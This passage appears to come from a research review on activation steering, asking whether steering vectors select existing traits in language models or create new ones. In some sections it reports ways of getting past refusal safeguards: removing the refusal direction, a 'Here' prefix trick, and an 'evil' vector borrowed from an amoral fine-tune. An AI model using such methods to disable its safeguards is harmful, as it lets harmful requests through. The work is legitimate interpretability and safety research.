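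Differences in *a* can come from the vector itself. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, made vectors from 38 multiple-choice datasets in six instruct models. For each vector, they divided the squared distance between the average hidden states of the two groups of example texts by the scatter within the groups. This ratio predicted how strongly the vector shifted the model's answers (r = 0.76). In artificial data with a known true direction, the ratio closely tracked how close the computed vector was to that direction. Some traits may therefore steer badly only because the example texts gave a poor estimate of the direction. Bas and Novak found no such relationship (r = −0.05), but they didn't divide the difference between the groups by the scatter, and they judged free text.

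A model can also hold information in a form that a difference-in-means vector cannot use. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, applied models' own output weights to their intermediate hidden states to see whether the right answer was readable there. Across 24 simple factual concepts and five models, the readability of the answer predicted steerability with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. On questions about capital cities in Gemma 2 2B, the output weights recovered only 28% of the answers at the best layer, while a trained non-linear probe recovered all of them.

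To test whether familiarity matters, researchers would need to estimate a and b separately for each trait, by measuring its log-odds without steering and at several moderate steering strengths. They could then compare b with how often the trait appears in an open training set such as Olmo 3's. They would also need vectors for traits that the model cannot show when prompted. Billa argues that no steering method can work when even a non-linear probe cannot detect the trait. Optimised vectors, which researchers adjust directly until the model produces a chosen output, would be the hardest test of that claim.

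## How much of a trait a vector can carry by itself

Billa claims that steering cannot work for a concept the model does not represent. This is plausible for vectors averaged from the model's own hidden states, but false for vectors that researchers train to produce a chosen output. A single trained vector can make a model reproduce hundreds of randomly chosen words while the model's weights stay fixed, and no model represents that particular list as a concept. So a vector can supply content of its own, which is the best evidence for the view that steering vectors create traits. This result does not settle whether trait vectors work the same way.

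### Averaged and optimised vectors

A difference-in-means vector can contain little information that the model did not already have. When the model writes the example responses itself, outside information enters only through the prompts and the judge's decisions about which responses to keep. A 50-word description of a character and a hundred such decisions add up to several hundred bits. Random sampling also adds noise to the vector, but this noise is unrelated to the trait.

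An optimised vector starts as random numbers. Researchers choose a prompt x and a target output y, and an algorithm adjusts the vector step by step until the frozen model makes y probable:

v* = the v that maximises Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁, v)

The sum runs over the tokens of y. Supervised fine-tuning maximises the same quantity by changing the weights. Each update to the vector depends on how the target differs from what the model would have written, so the vector ends up containing information about the target.

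Subtracting averages and training can give different vectors for the same job. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025), models learn what made-up codenames stand for, such as "City 12345" for London. Subtracting the average hidden state at the codename from the average at "London" gives a vector that works well in early layers. Trained vectors usually point in a very different direction, and they also differ from one training run to the next. Either way, the vector only links the codename to the city, and what the model can say about London comes from its weights.

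An averaged vector can also carry information from training data indirectly. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) subtracts a starting model's hidden states from those of its fine-tuned version and steers with the main direction of the difference. That direction can include whatever the fine-tuning added, so judging what a vector might have contributed requires knowing which model's hidden states were used to compute it.

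### Vectors that reproduce a sentence

The term "steering vector" originally referred to optimised vectors. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026), a later account of the work that introduced the term, describes them as vectors that made a model generate one exact sequence. Researchers later extended the term to vectors for concepts and traits.

The original experiments are those of Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*. They used the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers and hidden states of 768 numbers, and 256 sentences from film dialogue, books, news and Wikipedia. For each sentence they trained one vector. They then gave the model only a start-of-text token and the vector, and let it write the most probable token at each step. They measured the overlap with the target sentence using BLEU, where 100 is a perfect match:

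| Where they added the vector | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Token embeddings, at every token | 34.0 |
| Layer 6, at every token | 100.0 |
| Layer 6, at the first token only | 99.8 |
| Just before the output weights, at every token | 6.7 |

Steering fails when the vector is added just before the output weights, which shows how much the vector depends on later layers. A constant vector added there favours the same words at every step, so it cannot order the words in a sentence. When the vector is added in the middle of the network, later layers combine it with the words written so far.

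Subramani and colleagues trained eight vectors from different random starting points for each of 64 book sentences, and all eight recovered the sentence in 63 cases. Shorter vectors recovered sentences less accurately, with BLEU falling to 83.3 for vectors of 384 numbers and 43.4 for vectors of 192.

Averaging these vectors gave something closer to a modern trait vector. The researchers trained a vector for each of 100 positive and 100 negative restaurant reviews, then subtracted the negative average from the positive one. Averaging keeps what the reviews have in common and mostly removes what is specific to each one. Adding 1.5 times the difference to the vector for "the desserts were very bland" made the model write that the desserts were very tasty.

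### What "latent" means if any sentence will do

Subramani and colleagues hypothesised that the information needed to produce a target sentence "is already encoded within the model". As a control, they trained vectors for sentences with shuffled words and for random strings of tokens. The vectors recovered real sentences best, shuffled ones less well and random strings worst. They concluded that the vectors use the language model and do not simply memorise the text.

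But if nearly every sentence has a vector, calling a sentence "latent" in the model reveals little about what the model learned. A more useful measure is how much information the vector has to add. Specifying a sentence takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the model gives it. If GPT-2 gives each of 20 tokens a probability of 1/32, the sentence takes 100 bits. Twenty tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary of about 50,000 take 312. So even a vector that stored the text outright, and relied on the model's predictions for the rest, would do better on real sentences than on random tokens. The control shows that the model helps, but it isn't evidence against the vector storing the text.

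Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured this directly. They placed one trained vector before the text, as if it were an extra token, and looked for the longest passage that a frozen model could then predict with 99% accuracy. They also measured how many bits of uncertainty about the passage the vector removed. For Llama-3.1-8B:

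| Text | Longest passage, in tokens | Average bits removed |
|---|---|---|
| Old books | 1,568 | 4,866 |
| Fan fiction published after October 2024 | 1,568 | 4,769 |
| Random words | 792 | 4,541 |

The model could not have seen the new fan fiction during pretraining, and it could not have learned to predict a random list of words, yet the number of bits hardly changed. The prose passages were longer because the model could guess more of each one on its own.

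Even so, how much text a vector can store depends on the network that decodes it. Among models of about a billion parameters, the longest passage a vector could store ranged from 128 to 512 tokens, and older models made less use of vectors of the same size. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) cut models down to their first few layers and briefly retrained them to repair the damage. With Qwen3-8B, one vector could store 119 tokens when only the first layer was kept, 304 with the first four layers and 774 with the whole model.

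Tarasov and colleagues also found that the 99% accuracy depended on Kuratov and colleagues' test supplying the correct preceding words at every step. When Llama had to continue from its own output, an early mistake often ruined the rest, and average accuracy fell to 40%. Tarasov and colleagues could still store an average of 1,438 tokens and reproduce them perfectly when they lengthened the target one token at a time.

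The model could not use this stored text as it uses ordinary text. Tarasov and colleagues put a vector that encoded a passage in front of that passage and asked the model to choose the right continuation from four. Llama's accuracy fell from 61.9% to 40.8%. On a test where the model had to write its answer, accuracy fell almost to zero, whereas a random vector did little harm. The trained vector made the model produce particular words but impaired its normal abilities.

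Unlike a vector that stores text, a trait vector must make the model answer hundreds of new questions in character while keeping its answers sensible. Storing text therefore proves that a vector can contain new content, but not that it can contain a new disposition.

### Training only the constants

All these models had already learned language. Williams, Ryoo and colleagues (2024), in *Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases*, studied networks that had learned nothing. They left the weights random and trained only the biases, the constants that a network adds to each unit's input. Their basic network has one hidden layer:

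y(x) = Σ Aᵢ φ(Bᵢx + bᵢ)

Here x is the input, Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the random weights of hidden unit i, bᵢ is its bias, and φ is the activation function, which determines each unit's output from its input.

Their theorem covers any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs. For any error ε > 0 and failure probability δ > 0, there is a number of hidden units m such that, with probability at least 1 − δ, some choice of biases brings a random network of that width within ε of the function everywhere on the set.

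The theorem requires weights drawn uniformly from −R to R. The activation function must be continuous and exactly zero below some threshold. It must also allow networks to approximate any continuous function even when no parameter exceeds a limit smaller than R. ReLU, which turns negative inputs into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, meets these conditions.

The proof starts from a small network that computes the function well enough, with all its weights and biases chosen freely. A wide enough random network will, by chance, contain units with almost the same parameters as those in the small network. Very negative biases switch off all the other units, so the biases act much like the mask in Ramanujan and colleagues' image networks.

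The proof requires a width of 8.34 trillion units to match a network with one input, three hidden units and one output, allowing an error of 0.05 per parameter and a 10% chance of failure. Williams and colleagues call this bound very weak, and their experiments needed far fewer units. A single random network with 32,000 hidden units learned seven image-classification tasks, including handwritten digits and items of clothing, with a separate set of biases for each. On most tasks it did about as well as a network of the same size with all of its roughly 25 million parameters trained.

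Steering resembles bias training because adding v shifts the input of every unit in the next layer by a constant, but the theorem lets each bias vary freely. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 4,096 numbers in v determine the constants for 14,336 units in a layer's feed-forward block, so v can't produce most combinations of constants. Llama's activation function also approaches zero for very negative inputs but never reaches it. The theorem therefore doesn't prove that a steering vector can produce any behaviour.

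Trained constants gave the random image network an ability it didn't already have, so a trained vector's success isn't enough to show that the ability was already in the model, though this is a common inference. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) makes a cautious version of it. Its trained vectors improved models' mathematics nearly as much as full fine-tuning did. The paper adopts the "working assumption" that a vector can only amplify existing features, then counts these results as evidence for that view. But the results don't support it, because they would also be possible if vectors could create new features.

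In the same paper, vectors trained on the GSM8K school problems improved the Llama-3.1-8B base model's performance on MATH-500, a different test, more than full fine-tuning did. Stored answers would not help with new problems, so the model probably supplied most of the method. On GSM8K itself, Llama did noticeably worse with the vectors than with full fine-tuning. In most cases where the vectors fell short, small trained changes to the weights closed the gap, so constant vectors alone could not do everything that fine-tuning did.

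### Room for content, and how much of it a vector uses

The creation reading needs a vector with enough room for a trait. The theoretical limit is the count of numbers multiplied by the bits used for each:

| Quantity | Bits |
|---|---|
| Choosing one of ten trait settings | 3.3 |
| Information measured in one trained input vector for Llama-3.1-8B | about 4,900 |
| One vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each | 65,536 |
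| One vector for each of Qwen3-4B's 36 layers | about 1.5 million |
| Eight billion weights at 16 bits each | about 128 billion |

The ten settings are the high and low ends of the Big Five traits, as in Sun and colleagues' experiments. If the model already represents all ten, a vector needs only log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits to specify one of them, plus a few more for the strength. Every vector in the table can hold far more bits than that.

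The strongest argument that steering vectors create traits is that one vector can hold enough information to describe a new personality. Kuratov and colleagues stored 1,568 tokens in a single vector. That is roughly 1,200 words of prose, and a prompt of that length could describe an entirely made-up personality in detail, with rules and examples. However, Tarasov and colleagues' results make it doubtful that the model could act on a description stored in a vector. A weight-difference vector has room for far more information, including every dialogue in its training set.

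But a vector can contain much less information about a trait than its size suggests. Suppose a fraction f of all vectors of a given length would make the model show the trait. A working vector then contains −log₂ f bits about the trait, however many numbers it has. If one vector in ten works, that is about 3.3 bits, and the rest of the information in the vector doesn't affect whether the model shows the trait.

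Researchers could set lower and upper limits on this figure. If none of 1,000 random vectors produces the trait, f is probably below 0.3%, so a working vector contains at least 8.4 bits about it. The random controls in the Olmo 3 study are a small version of this test. For an upper limit, researchers could simplify the vector until it stops working. If it still works when each of its 4,096 numbers is reduced to its sign, 4,096 bits are enough. If five known features can replace it, about 76 bits to identify the features, plus their strengths, are enough.

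An upper limit of 76 bits would favour selection or combination, because 76 bits can't describe how an extravert handles hundreds of different questions, so the model must supply the rest. An upper limit of 4,096 bits wouldn't settle the question. Tarasov and colleagues found many nearly perpendicular vectors for the same text, which suggests that a large part of a trained vector is arbitrary. Sun and colleagues could also set half the entries in their weight-difference vectors to zero.

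### An assistant from a frozen base model

The LessWrong post *Post-training is not necessary for consistent assistant behavior from base models* describes trained vectors that made Qwen3-4B-Base answer questions, follow instructions and refer to itself as an AI assistant, even though the model had received no assistant training.

The simplest version adds one vector at each of the model's 36 layers, about 92,000 numbers. A larger version adds vectors at three points in every layer, about 276,000 numbers. The author trained the vectors on conversations from Tulu 3, a public instruction-tuning dataset, to make both the users' and the assistant's words more probable. The eleven runs used between 100 and 20,000 conversations. Two runs produced gibberish, and the author left them out of the evaluation.

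Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the others on 25 short conversations for following instructions, helpfulness, coherence and ending each turn properly. The best vectors came close to the official instruct version of the model. Vectors at three places in each layer scored half a point higher than vectors at one. The grades are a rough guide, since they did not reflect the author's finding, from checking by hand, that a run on 1,250 conversations beat one on 100.

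The main failure was that the model often wrote the user's next message instead of producing the marker that ends its own turn. One of the better runs, with its vectors at 1.5 times their trained strength, went six to eight exchanges before this happened. More training data made the problem worse. At three times the trained strength the model tended to answer in Spanish, and above four times it ended its reply immediately.

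The author concludes that base models already contain the representations an assistant needs. This conclusion is convincing for the content of the answers. The author truncated the training conversations to 256 tokens, so a run on 100 of them used at most 25,600 tokens. A model can't learn the history of Paris, or how to answer questions in general, from so little text.

The trained vectors contain 92,000 numbers, which is ample room for the assistant's manner: the polite replies, alternating turns and statements about being an AI that all appear in the training conversations. Williams and colleagues taught a random network to read digits by training just over a third as many numbers. When Lu and colleagues steered other base models with an averaged assistant vector, the models wrote mostly as therapists and consultants. The difference may be that the trained vectors supplied the AI identity,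 or that Qwen learned it from the large amount of conversation in its pretraining data.

Testing Pythia could help decide between these explanations. Pythia is a family of base models whose training text dates from 2020 or earlier and contains hardly any conversations with modern AI assistants. If the same method made Pythia consistently present itself as an AI assistant, the vectors would be supplying much of the role. If Pythia instead presented itself as a helpful librarian or a science-fiction robot, the vectors would be selecting the closest character it had learned from its training text. Pythia is a weaker model, so if the method simply failed, that would be little evidence for either explanation.

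### An "evil" vector from a fine-tuned relative

Zeng and colleagues added an "evil" vector to gpt-oss-20b, which they call the "base" although it is a fully trained assistant. Because gpt-oss-20b had refused to write the examples, they computed the vector from averages taken from AMORAL-GPT-OSS, a public version fine-tuned to prioritize completing a task over honesty and consent. AMORAL-GPT-OSS's responses scored 55.6 out of 100 for evil under evil instructions and 3.8 under the opposite ones.

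The vector had its largest effect on the original model at layer 14, where scores averaged about 62 on a scale from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 44.4. A spread that wide means that most answers scored near one end or the other. Some answers were still refusals, in which the model's written reasoning started towards harmful content and then returned to the safety policy. The scores come from gpt-oss-20b, which judged its own answers.

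The failed extraction doesn't show whether the original model lacked the trait or only declined to show it when the researchers asked for examples. The refusal left no evil responses to average, and the model could have refused whether or not it was able to write them.

The transferred vector is more informative because the layers above layer 14, which had never been through the amoral fine-tuning, turned one constant vector into harmful answers to a range of questions. The vector also did more than switch off refusals. One question asked what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet full of cash. A model has no reason to refuse that question, so one that had merely stopped refusing would still say to return the wallet.

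Both averages came from the model after its amoral fine-tuning, so subtracting one from the other removed whatever the fine-tuning had changed equally in the two sets of responses. The vector is therefore not simply a record of that fine-tuning, though it could still include anything the fine-tuning had added only to the evil responses. Without random-vector controls, it is also unclear how much of the effect came from disturbing the model's safety behaviour. On balance, the evidence favours the view that the original model already had the trait but did not show it.

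Researchers could check this without asking the original model to write anything objectionable. They could have it read the fine-tuned version's evil and harmless responses, average its hidden states over each set, and take the difference as a vector. If adding that vector also made the original model's answers evil, the original already had a usable direction for the trait. If it didn't, it would be more likely that the fine-tuned version had supplied something the original lacked. Neither result would show what pretraining contributed, because both models have had assistant training.

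### Invented words and invented traits

The experiments closest to a test with an invented trait use made-up words. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) proposed adding a new word to a model's vocabulary, freezing the model's weights, and training only the word's embedding, the vector that represents it at the input. Users can then put the word in a prompt like any other.

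In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained new words to control flattery, wrong answers, text length and some more complex concepts. They also prompted the models to define these words. One model's description of the word for wrong answers was "a lack of complete, coherent, or meaningful answers". The researchers then replaced the new word in the prompt with this description and measured whether it had the same effect.

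This last step could help test whether a vector creates a trait. If a short description works as well as the trained vector, the model already had what it needed to show the trait, and the vector mainly had to select it. A vector whose effect no description can reproduce is a better candidate for creation. The test is imperfect because some words in the descriptions seemed to people unrelated to the concept, yet changed the model's behaviour in a similar way. The concepts were also familiar. Flattery and wrong answers are common in pretraining text, so we would expect success with them if vectors select existing traits.

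The codename experiment has the same limitation, because "City 12345" is a new name for an old concept. Random word lists are new, but each is a single fixed output, not a disposition. Williams and colleagues' random networks contained nothing to select, but they classified images rather than generating text. None of these experiments trains a vector for an invented disposition in a language model and then tests it on new prompts.

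Such an experiment could compare a familiar trait with an equally complicated invented one, such as the praise-first, doubt-last habit described earlier. Researchers would train a vector for each trait on the same number of examples and increase that number until each vector worked on new questions. The familiar trait should need far fewer examples if vectors select traits, and about the same number if they create them. Repeating the training on a copy of the model with random weights would show how much either vector could do without pretraining.

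## Whether a working vector identifies an internal feature

A trained vector that produces a familiar trait need not be the model's own representation of that trait, even if the model supplied most of it. Supporters of both readings often conclude that such a vector is the trait's direction in the model, but its success shows only that later layers turn it into the trait. Much of the vector may do nothing, and quite different vectors may work just as well.

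### Different vectors with the same effect

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue that behaviour alone can never single out one steering vector, a problem they call non-identifiability. Let o(h) be the model's output scores when the hidden state at the steered layer is h. For a small added vector v,

o(h + v) ≈ o(h) + Jv

where the matrix J records how much each output score changes when each number in h changes slightly. If another vector v₀ satisfies Jv₀ = 0, then

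J(v + v₀) = Jv + Jv₀ = Jv

so v and v + v₀ act alike. All the vectors v₀ with this property make up the null space of J. For example, if a hidden state had three numbers and the output depended only on the first two, steering with (3, 1, 0) and with (3, 1, 5) would produce the same text. No test of the text could show which of the two was the model's representation.

A real model may not have a null space in this strict sense. Llama-3.1-8B has far more output scores than the 4,096 numbers in its hidden state, so every direction may have some effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath therefore treat directions with very small effects as null. They estimate that only 57 of the 4,096 dimensions matter in Llama, and 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B. But they based these estimates on how much the models' hidden states vary, not on how strongly the output responds. A direction along which states vary little can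 still have a large effect when a researcher steers along it.

J also changes with the prompt. For v and v + v₀ to act alike in general, v₀ must be in the null space of J for every prompt, and a direction that has no effect when the model gives career advice might have one when it writes a poem. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that testing more prompts won't help if all of them depend on the same few dimensions. That is true, but it is an open question whether prompts share these dimensions. The formula is also accurate only for small changes, and steering vectors are often large.

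Their experiments used the instruct versions of both models and five traits: formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They computed a vector v from contrasting prompts, added a random vector perpendicular to it, and compared the text produced using v with the text produced using the sum. In an earlier version of the study, which covered formality, politeness and humour, the average difference in trait score was 0.08 standard deviations for Qwen and 0.10 for Llama. Differences below 0.2 conventionally count as negligible.

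The size of the perturbation determines how surprising this is. The procedure requires a perturbed vector about as long as v. A perpendicular addition always makes a vector longer, so to keep the length within 5% of v's, the addition can be at most about a third as long as v. The cosine between v and the perturbed vector then stays above 0.95. Elsewhere the paper describes perturbations about as long as v, which would give a cosine of about 0.71. In both cases the perturbed vector still contains all of v.

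A more serious problem is that v may not have had any effect. In the earlier version, the researchers also steered with the random perpendicular vector by itself, and it scored between 96% and 101% of what v scored. The null-space argument implies that this vector should do nothing on its own. The most likely explanation is that neither vector changed the text much, or that the word-based scoring rules missed the change. In the Olmo 3 experiments, by contrast, random vectors had almost no effect while the trait vectors clearly worked.

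The same doubt applies to the most striking result, a pair of vectors with a cosine of −0.54 and a negligible difference in effect. Two such vectors could be equivalent. If they have equal length and share a component that acts on the output, and that component accounts for a fraction s of each one's squared length, their cosine is at least 2s − 1. A cosine of −0.54 therefore requires s to be at most 0.23, so at least 77% of each vector's squared length would have to come from inert components. Two vectors that both do nothing would also pass this test, as would v and −v. A convincing experiment would first show that v outperforms both a random vector and −v.

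A weaker form of the general point holds even without these experiments, and it follows from the selection reading. If the perpendicular part u in the earlier split a·r + u has no effect, every steering vector with the same a works equally well. The phrase "the extraversion vector" is therefore misleading because it implies there is only one, but this doesn't count against the view that the model already has an extraversion direction.

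Steering vectors can be perpendicular to each other and still work through a single direction, r. Each of k mutually perpendicular unit vectors can have a cosine of 1/√k with r. For 100 vectors the cosine is 0.1, so each would need to be ten times as long as r to have the same effect, and their sum would point exactly along r. Tarasov and colleagues found nearly perpendicular vectors for the same text, but this doesn't prove that a model has many separate features for it. If averaging such vectors gave a better one, they would probably share a direction. If it didn't, the later layers might be turning different inputs into much the same state, which researchers could check by comparing the steered states several layers further on.

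*Persona Trait Independence in Activation Steering Depends on Framework Design* reports a related mismatch between directions and behaviour in three families of models. The vectors for the Big Five and for Myers-Briggs were nearly perpendicular to one another, while those from a third, less systematic set of traits overlapped considerably. Subtracting from each vector its component along the earlier ones removed the overlap but hardly changed the models' behaviour.

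This result is unsurprising where the vectors overlapped little. If two vectors have a cosine of 0.2, removing the shared component from one takes away 4% of its squared length and leaves a vector with a cosine of 0.98 to the original. For the overlapping collection, the result suggests that the shared part contributed little to each vector's effect. Researchers therefore can't use the angle between two vectors to predict how much the traits will interfere during steering.

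A difference-in-means vector may also be an average over several directions, none of which it matches closely. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures this by computing the difference in hidden states for each pair of contrasting examples and taking its cosine with the averaged vector. If the individual differences have equal lengths and a typical cosine of 0.1 with one another, each will have a cosine of only about 0.32 with the average of many of them. The average could then steer well even though no pair's difference points mainly in that direction. Low cosines count against a single direction for the trait, but the model could still have learned all the directions involved during pretraining.

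### The same trait in different speakers

Researchers usually extract trait vectors while the model speaks as its default assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* (2026) repeats the extraction with prompts that make the model play other personas. The vector for a given trait, such as assertiveness, differed substantially between personas, and the differences followed a consistent pattern across traits and personas. They also corresponded to differences in how the vectors steered the model and how well they worked as probes. A vector that detects or controls assertiveness in the assistant may therefore work less well when the model plays another persona.

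As with the evil vectors from three text formats, each vector can be viewed as a common part plus a part specific to the persona. The correspondence with steering suggests that the specific part affects how the vector steers and isn't merely noise.

The model may represent assertiveness differently for each character, or the vectors may differ only because an assertive nurse and an assertive pirate use different words. Having the model read identical replies under every persona prompt would distinguish between these explanations.

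The LessWrong post *i and thou turning the mirror on the machine* comes close to this design. It keeps the chat template and the persona's content the same and varies only whether the model or the user has that persona. The two resulting vectors had a low cosine similarity at the end of the prompt, at the start of the response and on average over the response.

Noise in the vectors could also lower the cosine, but the author found that different samples gave the same vector. If two halves of the data give vectors with a cosine of 0.9, for example, noise would lower the cosine between two identical directions only to around 0.9. The low similarity therefore probably reflects a real difference between the model's states when it has a trait and its states when the user has it.

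Other evidence, however, suggests that one direction can work for many speakers. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) gave a model a choice between two tasks. The experiment added a preference vector, derived from the default assistant's choices, at the tokens describing one task and subtracted it at the tokens describing the other. Averaged over six personas, the probability of choosing the first task rose from about 0.05 to about 0.95 across the range of steering strengths. The increase was between 0.81 and 0.96 for every persona. Steering on only one task had roughly half the effect.

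In open-ended answers, the same vector seemed to make an evil persona more evil and a contrarian persona more contrarian. The vector apparently represents something like "what the current speaker favours", and the persona determines what that is. Another possibility raised in the paper is that the vector represents how closely the model follows the persona prompt. Either way, a researcher who tested the vector only on the evil persona could easily have labelled it an evil vector.

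These findings are compatible. Pushing in opposite directions on two tasks cancels whatever affects both tasks equally, including the persona's general manner, which ordinary trait steering does not do. The two papers also address different questions, because vectors that point in different directions can still work in each other's contexts if the part they share produces the effect. Dependence on the persona is evidence against one fixed direction per trait, but not against selection, since pretraining on novels and conversations could teach a model several versions of the same trait. It would favour combination if researchers found that the model builds each version from a shared direction and a separate representation of the speaker.

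### States that no prompt produces

Steering might also work by pushing a model into a state it would never otherwise be in. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that a steered hidden state almost surely differs from every state a prompt can produce. "Non-surjective" means prompts do not reach all possible states.

The proof compares two states. Let h(θ) be the state that the steered model computes at some token just before the vector is added, where θ stands for the model's weights. Let h′(θ) be a state from a different prompt without steering, and define

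g(θ) = ‖h′(θ) − h(θ) − v(θ)‖²

The steered state matches the natural one only when g(θ) = 0. If the network uses smooth activation functions, h and h′ are real-analytic in θ, meaning they equal their Taylor series near every point. A difference-in-means vector is a difference between averages of such states, so both it and g are real-analytic too.

A real-analytic function that isn't zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero, so randomly drawn weights have zero probability of landing there. Mishra and colleagues therefore need only one setting of the weights for which g is above zero, and they construct one for each case. They use earlier work by Nikolaou and colleagues on when two prompts share a state to extend the result from random initial weights to trained ones. Because there are only countably many prompts (they could be numbered in a list), the zero probabilities for each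 prompt still add up to zero.

Mishra and colleagues also consider a vector chosen to force a match. It can succeed at one token, but the states almost surely differ again at the next.

The result is less informative about traits than it sounds, because any countable set has this property. A number chosen at random between 0 and 1 is almost surely not a fraction, even though there are fractions arbitrarily close to it. The theorem holds for a steering vector a billionth of the usual length, and would generally hold even if v were exactly the direction the model uses for the trait. It is therefore not evidence against selection or against a single direction. It also doesn't rule out a prompt that produces the same text as steering, since different hidden states can lead to the same output.

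The distance between steered and natural states is more relevant. Mishra and colleagues measured it in three small instruct models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used ten harmful requests with the refusal direction removed, and ten ordinary questions with an evil persona vector added. The SipIt algorithm tried every token in the vocabulary at the first position to find one that reproduced the recorded state, then moved on to the next position.

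For natural states, the correct token had a distance of about zero and the next-best token was at least roughly ten times further away, so SipIt recovered every prompt. For steered states, it failed at the first token in all three models. Taking the nearest token at each position instead mostly recovered the original prompt, and the model answered this reconstructed prompt normally, without the steered behaviour.

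The failure at the first token was almost inevitable. A state there can depend only on that token and whatever fixed text comes before it, and no single opening word gives a model an evil personality. The nearest-token result is also what one would expect from a trait vector. Let h be the original state and h(t) the state that another token t would have produced. After steering, the squared distances are:

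to the original: ‖v‖²

to token t: ‖h(t) − h‖² + ‖v‖² − 2v·(h(t) − h)

If v is perpendicular to the differences between tokens, the last term is zero and the original token stays nearest however strong the steering is. So the result suggests that the evil vector doesn't work by making one word look like another. It gives little evidence about whether a longer prompt, such as a description of an evil character, could produce a nearby state.

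To test longer prompts, Mishra and colleagues put up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before the test request. With 32 or 64 examples, Llama often stopped refusing. But the distance between its natural states and the steered states was smallest with no examples and grew as examples were added. In the other models the distance also did not shrink, though it grew only slightly. The researchers conclude that examples and steering work by different mechanisms, and argue against the belief model, which treats the two as interchangeable.

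This result could count against selection, because it suggests that the vector does not increase whatever the examples increase. But raw distance is a poor test of whether they have the same effect. Suppose steering moves a state 5 units along v, and the examples move it the same 5 units plus 8 perpendicular units because the context is longer and on different topics. The distance to the steered state would rise from 5 to 8, even though the examples had reproduced the vector's whole effect. It would be better to measure how far the examples move the state along v, compared with examples of harmless requests.

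Identical text can also come from different hidden states. When the Llama model was told to copy a steered answer, it did so word for word, but its hidden states did not match those produced by steering. Matching behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a prompt and a vector use the same representation.

They also compared steering with a simple trick that makes the model start its answer with the word "Here". The table gives the share of 572 harmful requests that each model did not refuse, judged by whether the answer contained a stock refusal phrase:

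| Model | No attack | "Here" | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 39.7% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, trained to resist attacks on its hidden states | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

In the last model, steering changed the behaviour but the textual trick did not. The researchers therefore warn against treating steering results as evidence of what users could achieve with prompts. The result is less decisive about where the behaviour comes from, because the refusal direction contains no information about how to write a phishing email, so the content of any such answer must have come from the model.

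### How far from normal, and whether it matters

Steering too strongly makes text incoherent, plausibly because it pushes hidden states too far from those that occur naturally. *Why Steering Works* (2026) assumes that natural hidden states lie near a curved surface, or manifold, inside the much larger space of possible states, but it doesn't specify the surface's shape. As steering moves a state away from that surface, the later layers process it less reliably.

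*Steering at the Source* reports results that fit this account. Pushing instruct models towards extreme personas, such as evil or chronically helpless ones, reduced coherence sooner and more steeply than pushing them towards neutral behaviour. Yet for all personas except hallucination, scores on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, changed by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths where free text had become incoherent. A normal test score therefore does not prove that a steered model's internal state is normal.

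A straight steering vector can also be the wrong tool if the model's states lie on a curved surface. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) studies questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. If a model arranges the days in a circle, a straight line between two of them cuts across the middle, where there is no day. Steering along a curve fitted to the model's natural states gave more natural outputs than steering in a straight line. The paper also started from natural sequences of outputs and computed the hidden states that would produce them. Those states followed the same curved paths.

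Such results are evidence against describing a concept by a single direction, though days of the week are an example that favours this conclusion because they form a cycle. Extraversion runs from low to high, so a straight line may approximate it better, at least over a moderate range. Where the natural path curves, the model can still have its own representation of the concept, but the steering vector only roughly approximates one stretch of that path.

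*Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations* (2026) offers a tool that could help test whether a trait depends on unnatural states. The paper trains a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators, to learn which of a language model's hidden states are typical. Related methods can make an unrealistic image realistic while keeping its content, and the paper applies the same idea to steering.

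Researchers could steer a model towards extraversion, use the diffusion model to bring each state closer to typical ones, and score the text again. If the extraversion remained while coherence recovered, the vector would be more likely to have selected or combined existing features. If the extraversion disappeared, the vector might have worked only through unusual states. But the correction might also have removed a rare, genuine trait, so the test would need a comparison with states from a model made extraverted by a prompt.

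### Three heads for six personas

*Steering at the Source* also looks for where a persona direction enters the residual stream. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the direction changed gradually in the early layers, turned sharply after the attention block in layer 20, and then changed little. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the sharp turn came at layer 14. Steering the output of that attention block strongly increased the trait, while steering the feed-forward blocks had little effect.

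An attention block adds together the outputs of many heads. The paper measures how much each head contributes to the persona direction by taking the dot product of the head's difference-in-means vector with the vector for the whole block. In each model, the same three heads stood out for all six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser" (chronically helpless). Steering any one of the three raised the trait scores, though which head worked best depended on the persona.

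The paper also removed heads while a system prompt specified a persona for Qwen. Setting the highest-contributing heads in layers 20, 15 and 19 to zero, one layer after another, sharply reduced the trait scores. Removing random heads did not, nor did removing high-contributing heads from two layers where steering had little effect. Coherence and MMLU scores stayed stable. This is evidence of use, the strongest of the four senses in which a model can have a trait, because the model depended on these heads to express a persona without any steering vector. The evidence involves more than three heads, though, since trait scores fell as heads were removed across three layers.

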